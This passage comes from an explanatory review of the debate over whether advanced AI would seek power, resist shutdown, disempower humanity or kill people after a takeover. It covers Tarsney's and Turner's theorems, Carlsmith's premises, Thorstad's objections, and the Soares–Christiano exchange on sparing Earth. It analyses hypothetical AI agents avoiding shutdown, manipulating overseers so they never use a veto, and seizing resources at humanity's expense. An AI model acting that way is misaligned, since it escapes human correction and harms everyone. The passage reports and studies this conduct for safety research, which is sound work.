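If two options have the same expected utility, the agent picks one of them at random.

The random agent can now choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

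Tarsney tests four ways of ranking positions by power:

| Name | When one position has more power than another | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other position's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | It offers all the other position's lotteries, and every small variation on them | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, but after exchanging some outcomes in the other position's lotteries | Weak |
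| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, but after exchanging some outcomes in the other position's lotteries | Strict |

Proposition 1 covers inclusion, where the more powerful position offers every lottery the other does, plus some extra ones. Some random agents like one of the extra lotteries best, so they choose the more powerful position. The others can get their favorite lottery from either position, so they choose between the two at random. A random agent is therefore more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, but not certain to.

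Under interiority, every agent can do better in the stronger position. It can take the lottery it likes best in the weaker position and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. By Proposition 2, a random agent therefore chooses the stronger position with probability 1. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

These two propositions support parts of the informal argument. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power by inclusion, and usually more. Free information can't reduce an agent's range of lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may improve an agent's chances at whatever it attempts, which would count as interiority. Tarsney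 considers this last link more tenuous, because the assumption that resources help with every possible end is quite idealized.

Inclusion and interiority rarely apply exactly to real choices, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Permuted inclusion covers many more cases by counting how much an agent can do without regard to which outcomes it can bring about. But Proposition 3 is that this ranking is only weakly convergent. Tarsney's example has three outcomes. Going up leads to a fixed lottery, and going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

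| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down gives the agent more power by this measure, because exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first lottery from going down, and going down also offers an extra lottery. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it has the opposite preference, and the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway. The two preferences are equally likely, so the chance that the agent goes down is exactly 50%.

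Under permuted interiority, the stronger position includes small variations on all of the exchanged lotteries. Proposition 4 is that these variations make a random agent more likely than not to choose the stronger position. Some agents would slightly prefer the weaker position to an exact copy of it with the outcomes exchanged, but choose the stronger position because they like one of the variations even more. A particular agent may still choose the weaker position if it strongly prefers outcomes that only that position offers.

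### Why no ranking covers every case

None of these four rankings can compare every pair of positions. Proposition 5 rules out predicting the random agent's choices with any complete ranking, including one that gives each position a score, such as the highest probability the agent could give to an event, averaged over all possible events.

The proof compares two positions with the same set of outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome, and the rest are then equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Which is better depends on the kind of agent. An agent that is easy to please is happy with every outcome except one, while an agent that is hard to please wants only one outcome and considers the rest worthless. With ten outcomes, and utilities of 0 or 1, their expected utilities are:

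| | Eliminate one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please eliminates the outcome it dislikes, while the agent that is hard to please increases the chance of the outcome it wants. Someone who knows only that the agent is random has no basis for predicting which it will do. A distribution can meet all three of Tarsney's conditions whether it nearly always produces agents that are easy to please or agents that are hard to please, so no ranking can be right for both kinds of distribution.

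Turner's formula gives every state a number, but that number depends on how likely each reward function is, so the formula does not contradict Proposition 5. Using it to compare such positions requires an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power would not have to choose between eliminating a bad outcome and promoting a good one. An agent that is easy to please could use it to avoid the one outcome it dislikes, and an agent that is hard to please could use it to get the one outcome it wants. For any agent that maximises expected utility, no position can be better than absolute power.

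Nobody is likely to have absolute power in this sense, but a position that lets an agent bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty has almost as much expected utility as absolute power would. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about a superintelligence with a good chance of controlling almost everything than about a system choosing between two limited kinds of influence.

An agent that would benefit from power might still not seek it. If its present prospects are worth 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, absolute power can add at most 0.05, and a small risk or cost could outweigh that. If they are worth 0.1, it could gain as much as 0.9. Tarsney also points out that future AI systems may live in a world like the present human one, where even the most powerful individuals can't realistically expect to get close to absolute power, and trying is risky. Seeking power can also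 rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, instrumental convergence might be of relatively little use for predicting what AI systems would do.

### What the results assume

Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Omohundro's talk gives the usual argument for expecting advanced AI to do so. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle without ending up better off. Competitors exploit such mistakes, and Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove them from its own design in advance, which would bring it closer to maximising expected utility.

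Bostrom's reason for doubt is that an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose very little from them, and correcting them takes effort. Tarsney is also sceptical that training or self-improvement must produce expected utility maximisers. An AI system might instead have an aversion to seeking power, whatever the consequences. No ranking could then be absolutely convergent, because the aversion might be strong enough to prevent any particular action. If we know nothing about the system, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion to it. Tarsney therefore thinks a random agent might still be more likely than not to choose power, but he leaves the full question open.

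Turner's theorems describe optimal policies in worlds the agent can fully observe. Real systems seldom learn optimal policies for complicated tasks and usually have only partial information. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say explicitly that they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

All of the theorems' predictions about "most" agents also depend on what we know about an agent's goals. The shuffled rewards and random utilities represent an observer's ignorance of those goals, but developers try to give their systems particular ones. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an intermediate case, in which the agent's goal is consistent with its training but otherwise random. Under the paper's assumptions, such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, because many goals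 that fit the training equally well favor different outcomes there. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have nearly random goals. They might predictably have values that make them avoid power, or values close enough to ours that they would use it harmlessly.

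## Does a reason to seek power become a decision to disempower humanity?

The results on instrumental convergence concern what would be useful to an agent. Predicting human disempowerment also requires showing that the agent would act on what is useful to it, and would keep doing so even if people permanently lost control of their future as a result. Much of the debate about this step starts from the six-premise argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

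### Carlsmith's argument

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith's premises are that, by 2070:

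1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, say more than $1 trillion of damage.
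5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the product at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate highly unstable. A small increase in the probability of every premise can double the product. If all six were equally probable, raising each from about 61% to about 68% would raise the product from 5% to 10%.

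A reason to seek power becomes a decision in the fourth premise, the first in which AI systems act. The fifth premise adds that nothing stops them before people have lost all power. Both premises rest on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. None of the six premises requires anyone to die, so the argument could succeed in full without predicting extinction.

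Carlsmith tries not to assume that AI systems maximise a utility function. This lets his argument cover more realistic systems, but it also weakens the link between having an incentive and acting on it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they don't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed them to behave that way. Grace accepts that many utility maximisers would want to control nearly everything if they cared enough about the distant future. She questions whether companies will build systems that come close to being utility maximisers, since their owners would find them harder to use safely.

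### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

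Thorstad illustrates the differences with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he does pursue it, in that he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

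Goal Realization is the easiest of these claims to defend, although Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of what promoting a goal means. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, the theorems about power support the claim under their assumptions.

An agent that has a reason to seek power will not necessarily seek it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail. Some people have replied that a superintelligence would have to give up much less to gain power. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about its desires. He is right about sacrifices such as lost time,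 which one agent may mind and another may not. But the chance of failure also matters, and it falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever the agent wants.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends on how these considerations balance. Suppose an agent expects *v* units of value if it leaves people in control. If it tries to take power, it succeeds with probability *p*, and what it can then do is worth *V* units. If it fails, it gets nothing. The agent also gives a weight *k* to people staying in control, which it loses only if it succeeds. It tries to take power if

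*p* × (*V* − *k*) > *v*

The numbers below are invented, with *v* fixed at 3.

| Weight on people staying in control, *k* | Chance of success the agent needs if the prize, *V*, is 10 | Chance of success it needs if the prize is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 30% | More than 3% |
| 5 | More than 60% | More than 3.2% |
| 8 | It never tries | More than 3.3% |
| 98 | It never tries | It never tries |

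When the prize is 10, a weight of 8 restrains even an agent that is certain to succeed, just as Thorstad's scruples would keep him from robbing the bank. The same weight makes almost no difference when the prize is 100.

Thorstad names the two ways an agent's values could fail to restrain it. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment (*k* is too small). In "rapid swamping", it values what it could achieve with power so highly that this outweighs the harm (*V* is too large). A slightly misaligned agent need not have either fault, so Thorstad thinks that someone who expects a catastrophe has to show that training will produce one of these extreme kinds of misalignment, not just some misalignment. Grace makes a similar point about people, whose values also differ from one another. Nobody knows how close an AI system's values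 need to be to ours.

The bank example is reassuring only about agents that have scruples. Omohundro's chess robot, which wants only to win games, has a *k* of zero. The prize could also be far larger. A bank robber gets some money and has one lifetime to spend it, while a system that took over could put nearly all of the world's resources toward its goals. As Tarsney argued, near-absolute power would usually tempt an agent whose other prospects were poor.

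Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the view that AI systems might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they give at least a modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries. But states also have rivals that can fight back, so their restraint is weak evidence about how a system without rivals would behave. A modest weight on human welfare would also restrain a system only when it had a modest amount to gain. A rule against disempowering people would be more secure. Many people would not commit robbery for any sum, and an AI system that treated disempowering people the same way would refuse however much it stood to gain.

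### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Since informal arguments have not persuaded sceptics, Thorstad asks whether the theorems of Turner and colleagues can establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He thinks they cannot, because they are about avoiding shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people might be unable to stop a system already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't explain why the system would try.

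Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. If true, this would fill the gap, and Thorstad considers two ways to support it. The first is that agents will take resources to keep their own options open and to prevent people from closing them off. But an agent might have fewer options in a world without people, since it would have fewer others to interact with, and it can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that seeking power is dangerous in itself. But power in these theorems is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that ability in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

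Thorstad is right that the theorems don't predict disempowerment. But resistance to shutdown can start a conflict as well as prolong one. If people might switch off an agent with a harmless goal, it has a reason to weaken their control over it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that this reason applies to almost any goal an agent regards as settled, because the agent is less likely to achieve a goal that people might override. This argument doesn't depend on how probable different goals are. The agent could respond by removing its overseers, but it could also comply with them, influence them or make itself indispensable. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out killing people, but not manipulating them so that they never used their veto. Clark concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict what an agent will do without knowing the incentive's size. The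 incentive can also reverse if an agent is unsure what its goal should be, since it may then have a reason to let people correct it.

Thorstad's second objection uses an imaginary place, Dreamland, to show how easily the same reasoning could lead to a comforting conclusion. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state in Turner's small world with a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can stay where it is or move to any other state in the network, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms, so the theorem about preserving options implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. Yet each state there could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. With a single shutdown state and the random rewards used earlier, 24% of agents that cared only about their long-run average reward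 shut themselves down. About 76% of such agents enter a Dreamland with 10 states, and about 97% enter one with 100.

If this prediction is right, we could easily make AI systems safe by teaching them about Dreamland. If it is wrong, presumably an intelligent agent would realise that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but he points out that it abandons the method behind the original prediction, which also relied on counting states. A defender of the theorems could reply that states in the outside world differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as how many chess games the agent wins, while states in Dreamland don't. That seems correct, but the original prediction then depends on an assumption about what agents care about.

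The final objection is about what "most" means in these theorems. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four values to the four acts, and helping her is best in only 6 of them. That doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a criminal, or that he would be more likely to commit a crime if there were more crimes to choose from, because he did not get his values at random. Similarly, most ways of shuffling an AI system's values might favor avoiding shutdown even if its training had made it very unlikely to end up with any of them. We need to know how training selects goals before we can say how likely the system is to avoid shutdown.

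### Trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind address this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider the set of all goals for which an agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the agent's behavior. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal from this set at random.

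The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it visited in training. For any goal in the set that makes shutting down the best choice, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent met neither state in training, so the altered goal still fits its training. But the altered goal favors carrying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of once. If *n* states can replace shutdown in this way, then for every goal that favors shutdown, at least *n* others favor avoiding it. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favor avoiding shutdown, the same fraction as in the simple choice between a fixed outcome and *n* others.

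This partly answers Thorstad's point about shuffled values, because Krakovna and Kramar shuffle only the rewards that training left undetermined. But they list several simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal, that it cares enough about later rewards and that no reward is negative. The last assumption excludes agents for which continuing to run would be worse than being shut down. Training might also favor some of the compatible goals over others, and a system trained on a very wide range of material may rarely meet a completely unfamiliar situation. The proof also concerns avoiding shutdown, which Thorstad objects is not the same as disempowering humanity.

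*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It shows that a way of making decisions tends to seek power if it is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the goal can redirect the agent from one choice to another. Many kinds of decision-making have this property, including some that involve learning, so the theorems are relevant to far more systems. But the tendency is across many possible goals, and a particular system has only the goals that its training gave it.

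Turner came to doubt that his original theorems were useful. In May 2023, he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In the theorems, a reward function describes what the agent is trying to maximise, whereas rewards in training are signals that change how a system behaves, and the system need not come to value them. Turner wrote that his follow-up work with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically, so his note does not retract everything he proved about power or argue that AI systems will not seek it.

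### What random desires would favor

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if its desires were random. Unlike the agents in Tarsney's model, which care only about final outcomes, Sia may also care about how it reaches them. If it wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to disempower humanity.

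On these assumptions, if Sia faces a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages many random values, so the act is rarely the best or worst option. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with 33% each without this bias.

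Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Two of the three possible results come from keeping its desires. If the values of all three are drawn independently from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

Finally, Sia favors choices that lead to more choices, for the same reason that random agents usually gave up a fixed outcome to keep their options open.

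Gallow doesn't find a general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He shows that wanting more choices can conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. With up to ten rounds, Sia has eleven possible plans, because it can take the safe option in any round or never take it. If it is equally likely to adopt each plan, there is a 91% chance that it will pull the trigger in the first round.

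The biases can also conflict. An early act that leads to more choices may leave more to chance, and Gallow told a critic that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the critic's example. The same problem arises with human extinction. Killing everyone might remove a threat to Sia's future choices, but it would also remove agents who create choices for Sia, and the plan's success could depend on how people responded, which would be hard to predict.

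Even if the biases favored extinction, extinction might still be very unlikely. When people pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to choose either.

Gallow's model probably understates how much agents with recognisable goals would converge, because it treats the value of a result reached one way as independent of the value of the same result reached another way. An agent that wanted a million paperclips would presumably value them about equally whether it had rented the factory or bought it. Tarsney's model fits such an agent better, and in that model, better means to the same results are attractive. Gallow can reasonably answer that we shouldn't assume in advance that an agent is indifferent to how it gets what it wants. Which model is more useful depends on the kinds of goals real systems have.

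### When one agent's power is another's loss

An agent could gain a great deal of power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each can get any toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. When agents want different things and aren't willing to defer, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss, because each can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it.

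In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales thinks that some arguments overlook this because they use "power" in two senses. Instrumental convergence is about "power to", the ability to do a wide range of things. Power that one party has only at another's expense is a kind of "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who became rich by curing cancer would gain power to do many things, and so would the patients. So we can't conclude that people will lose power just because AI systems gain it.

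Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment that AI systems might cause:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
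- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and flourishes there, while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy and people have little say in the future of civilisation as a whole. Evidence that AI systems might disenfranchise humanity is therefore not by itself evidence that they would make people's lives worse, let alone end them.

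An AI system might have a reason to seek power over people, either to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this reason would be strongest in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where a system is capable enough to control people but still needs their labor or could be hindered by their resistance. A much more capable system might have no use for controlling people, but it could still harm them by taking resources they need.

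How far a system would go also depends on the scope of its goals. A program whose only goal is to give good advice about one stock trade within the next minute has little reason to control civilisation. One whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales concludes that the case that AI systems would radically disempower humanity is relatively strong if they are vastly more capable than people, have such unlimited goals and pursue power without restraint. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

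### The steps that survive

Despite these objections, Goal Realization still holds for many goals, especially those that take a long time or a lot of resources to achieve. Goal Pursuit holds in a weaker form, because an agent with such a goal has some reason to seek power but may have stronger reasons not to. Nobody has shown that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds for intelligent agents in general. A conditional version is much easier to defend. If a system consistently maximises expected utility, has large and long-term goals that conflict with people's, gives little weight to people's control over the future and has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, it will probably try to disempower them. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises therefore need evidence that real systems will come close enough to this description, and instrumental convergence alone can't provide it.

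The danger could still be serious without a general proof that agents will seek power. Tarsney notes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find a lack of support for that claim, and don't offer a comprehensive case against it. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad thinks the unusual level of international concern about AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. But a government could reasonably act on a risk much smaller than 50% if the possible loss were permanent and affected everyone.

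The chance of disempowerment isn't negligible in Gallow's own model either. Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random and it has *n* available acts, the chance that it chooses any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If disempowering humanity were one of four acts, the chance would be at least 12.5%. If it were one of ten, the chance would be at least about 0.2%, but could be much higher. These figures depend on how we divide up Sia's options and on the assumption that its desires are random, so they are not estimates for real systems. Gallow thinks a better answer will require empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

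## Would an AI system that already held all power leave people alive?

Suppose a misaligned AI system, or a group of them, has taken over and holds effectively all power. People are still alive but have no realistic chance of taking power back, so the system does not need to kill anyone to gain or keep it. Many would expect such a system to leave people alone from then on, since it would seem to gain nothing from their deaths and could find plenty of room elsewhere in the solar system.

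### How indifference could kill

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them if its goals would benefit from more resources. Burning living things as fuel would let it carry out its other plans slightly sooner. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The Sun contains vastly more energy, but the AI could use both, so it has a reason to harvest living things whenever they yield more energy than the harvest uses up.

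It could also kill everyone indirectly. An agent that wanted as much of the Sun's energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of machines around the Sun that captures nearly all its light, and Earth would freeze. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying under Soares's post, thought it more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. In all these cases *w*, the weight the agent gives to human survival, is zero, and the deaths are a foreseen side effect.

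The essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that a misaligned system would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because species and human groups with conflicting goals have often coexisted without catastrophe. But in Soares's argument, people die because the system ignores them. Past coexistence is also weak evidence, since the stronger side usually either couldn't take everything or had no use for it.

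Soares's argument depends on the agent wanting a great deal of energy. An AI with modest goals might use a few gigawatts and stop. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, gives several reasons not to rely on this. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might find that the easiest way to get its work done was to build a harder-working one. And an AI whose goals had a hundred parts would still want more energy if just one part always benefited from it. These are reasons to expect that some system would expand, and one might be enough if the others let it. They don't show that the system holding all the power would be one that wanted to expand.

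### Earth's share of the sunlight

Even an AI that did want to expand might not miss something as small as Earth. Yudkowsky put a number on how small it is. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million km. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 km and blocks a disc of that sphere, so its share of the Sun's output is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

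or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up that share of its income. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who might like it.

Yudkowsky argues that people don't spend even a tiny part of their wealth on a goal they don't have just because it is cheap. This doesn't imply that Arnault never gives anything away. But if he spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of things he could spend it on. The size of the solar system therefore doesn't protect people from an agent with a *w* of exactly zero.

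An agent that cared about keeping people alive would not need a large solar system to do so. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The comparison with Arnault does not address how likely an AI is to want people alive, and Yudkowsky says he meant it only as a reply to the claim about size.

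### Could people earn their survival?

Perhaps people could pay for the sunlight they used. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries:

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
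| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Freedonia gains even though it is faster at both jobs, because it spends 8 hours making the extra buns instead of 9 hours making the hotdogs.

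This arithmetic compares trading with not trading, on the assumption that Sylvania keeps its land and its people stay alive. It doesn't show whether Freedonia would gain more by taking the land. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use the sunlight on a plot of land to make goods worth 5 to an AI system, and that the system's own machines could use it to make goods worth 500. The system would gain at most 5 by trading with the people there, but 500 by clearing them away.

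A worker can also have something to sell and still not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point with horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the invention of the automobile. Horses could still do some work, but often not enough to pay for their hay. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people won't share the horses' fate, partly because AI is a poor substitute for some human work and partly because people will control the wealth that AI creates. The second reason no longer applies after a takeover. The first might leave people with something to trade, but not necessarily at a price that would cover the land and energy they used.

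Soares thinks the same reasoning explains why people keep cows. We can't yet rearrange the matter in a cow into anything more useful than a cow. A sufficiently capable AI could turn human bodies into something it would rather trade with, or into machines it wouldn't have to pay.

An economic model by Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a more hopeful answer. Thompson, who revised the paper in June 2026, grants that the AI gives human welfare no weight and is strong enough to take anything it likes. It wants zinc for making paperclips, and people produce zinc. If it takes everything, it gets a large amount *S* once, but people then have little reason or ability to produce more, so it gets only a small amount *s* in each later period. If it taxes them instead, it gets a moderate amount *T* in every period. Its discount factor δ, like the γ in Turner's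 theorems, is closer to 1 the more patient it is. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes people when δ is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to act like a rational autocrat who keeps his subjects productive. Even an AI with only one chance to take anything might pay people in advance, because they could otherwise refuse to produce anything for it to steal.

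These results hold only if human production remains worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same resources. If its machines could produce 60 per period on the land once people were gone, the AI would do better to take everything than to collect the tax of 40, however patient it is. Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, since even an AI that is better than people at producing zinc might find its computing power more valuable for designing spacecraft. Here Thompson treats the AI's computing power as scarce but ignores the sunlight, land and minerals that people use. The AI could also save computing power by building simple machines to do the mining. Thompson's model is therefore most convincing for a period in which an AI holds power but still needs human labor. People who survived in that period might also be miserable, since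 Thompson accepts that the same incentives could apply to a slave-owner.

### The price of sparing people

If people can't make it worthwhile for the system to keep them alive, they survive only if it is willing to give something up for them. Christiano's first objection to Soares was that Soares hadn't estimated how much. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing people. He thought the larger loss from sparing them would come from expanding more carefully to keep Earth livable, which would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

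An expanding AI would lose very little by waiting a month, because nearly all the resources it could ever use are in other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe takes billions of years to carry them out of reach. If it lost them at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it one part in 120 billion. Giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth would be an even smaller loss, because that sunlight is a tiny share of the output of one star. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether an AI would have any inclination to accept such losses, but hardly at all about their size.

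We can state the condition exactly with the utility function from the start of the report, *U* = *G* + *w* × *L*. Assume that *G*, the value of everything else the agent wants, is proportional to its resources, and let *G* be 1 if it uses all the resources it can ever reach. Sparing people costs it a share *c*. It then gets

- 1 if it lets everyone die;
- (1 − *c*) + *w* if it spares them.

It spares people if *w* is greater than *c*. The table applies this rule to the two ends of Christiano's range.

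| Weight on human survival, *w* | If sparing people costs 1 part in a billion | If it costs 1 part in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Spares them | Spares them |
| 1 in 100 billion | Lets them die | Spares them |
| 1 in 100 trillion | Lets them die | Lets them die |
| 0 | Lets them die | Lets them die |

Soares is right about the last row, but even an agent close to complete indifference can reach the first. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on honoring gods that many of them doubt exist, and on treating fictional characters well. He adds that tiny preferences could also work against us. If *w* were slightly negative, the agent would give up a small amount of resources to have people dead, even if it had no use for their atoms.

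Christiano thought the main question was whether an AI would care about people even a tiny amount, and he complained that the post didn't address it. Soares answered that he had written only about utterly indifferent agents, and that whether AI systems will be like that is a separate question. That is a fair defense, but it means the post alone doesn't give a reason to expect extinction after a takeover.

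The resources needed to keep people alive also depend on what the system preserves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, thinks in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that preserving Earth as it is would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AI systems will eventually have. Keeping people in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere around them would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might take about a trillionth. A system that cared only slightly about people might therefore keep them alive but not preserve the world they live in. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly describes a future in which humanity survives with a tiny share of the universe's resources because AI systems slightly favor its welfare.

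### Caring a little without spending a little

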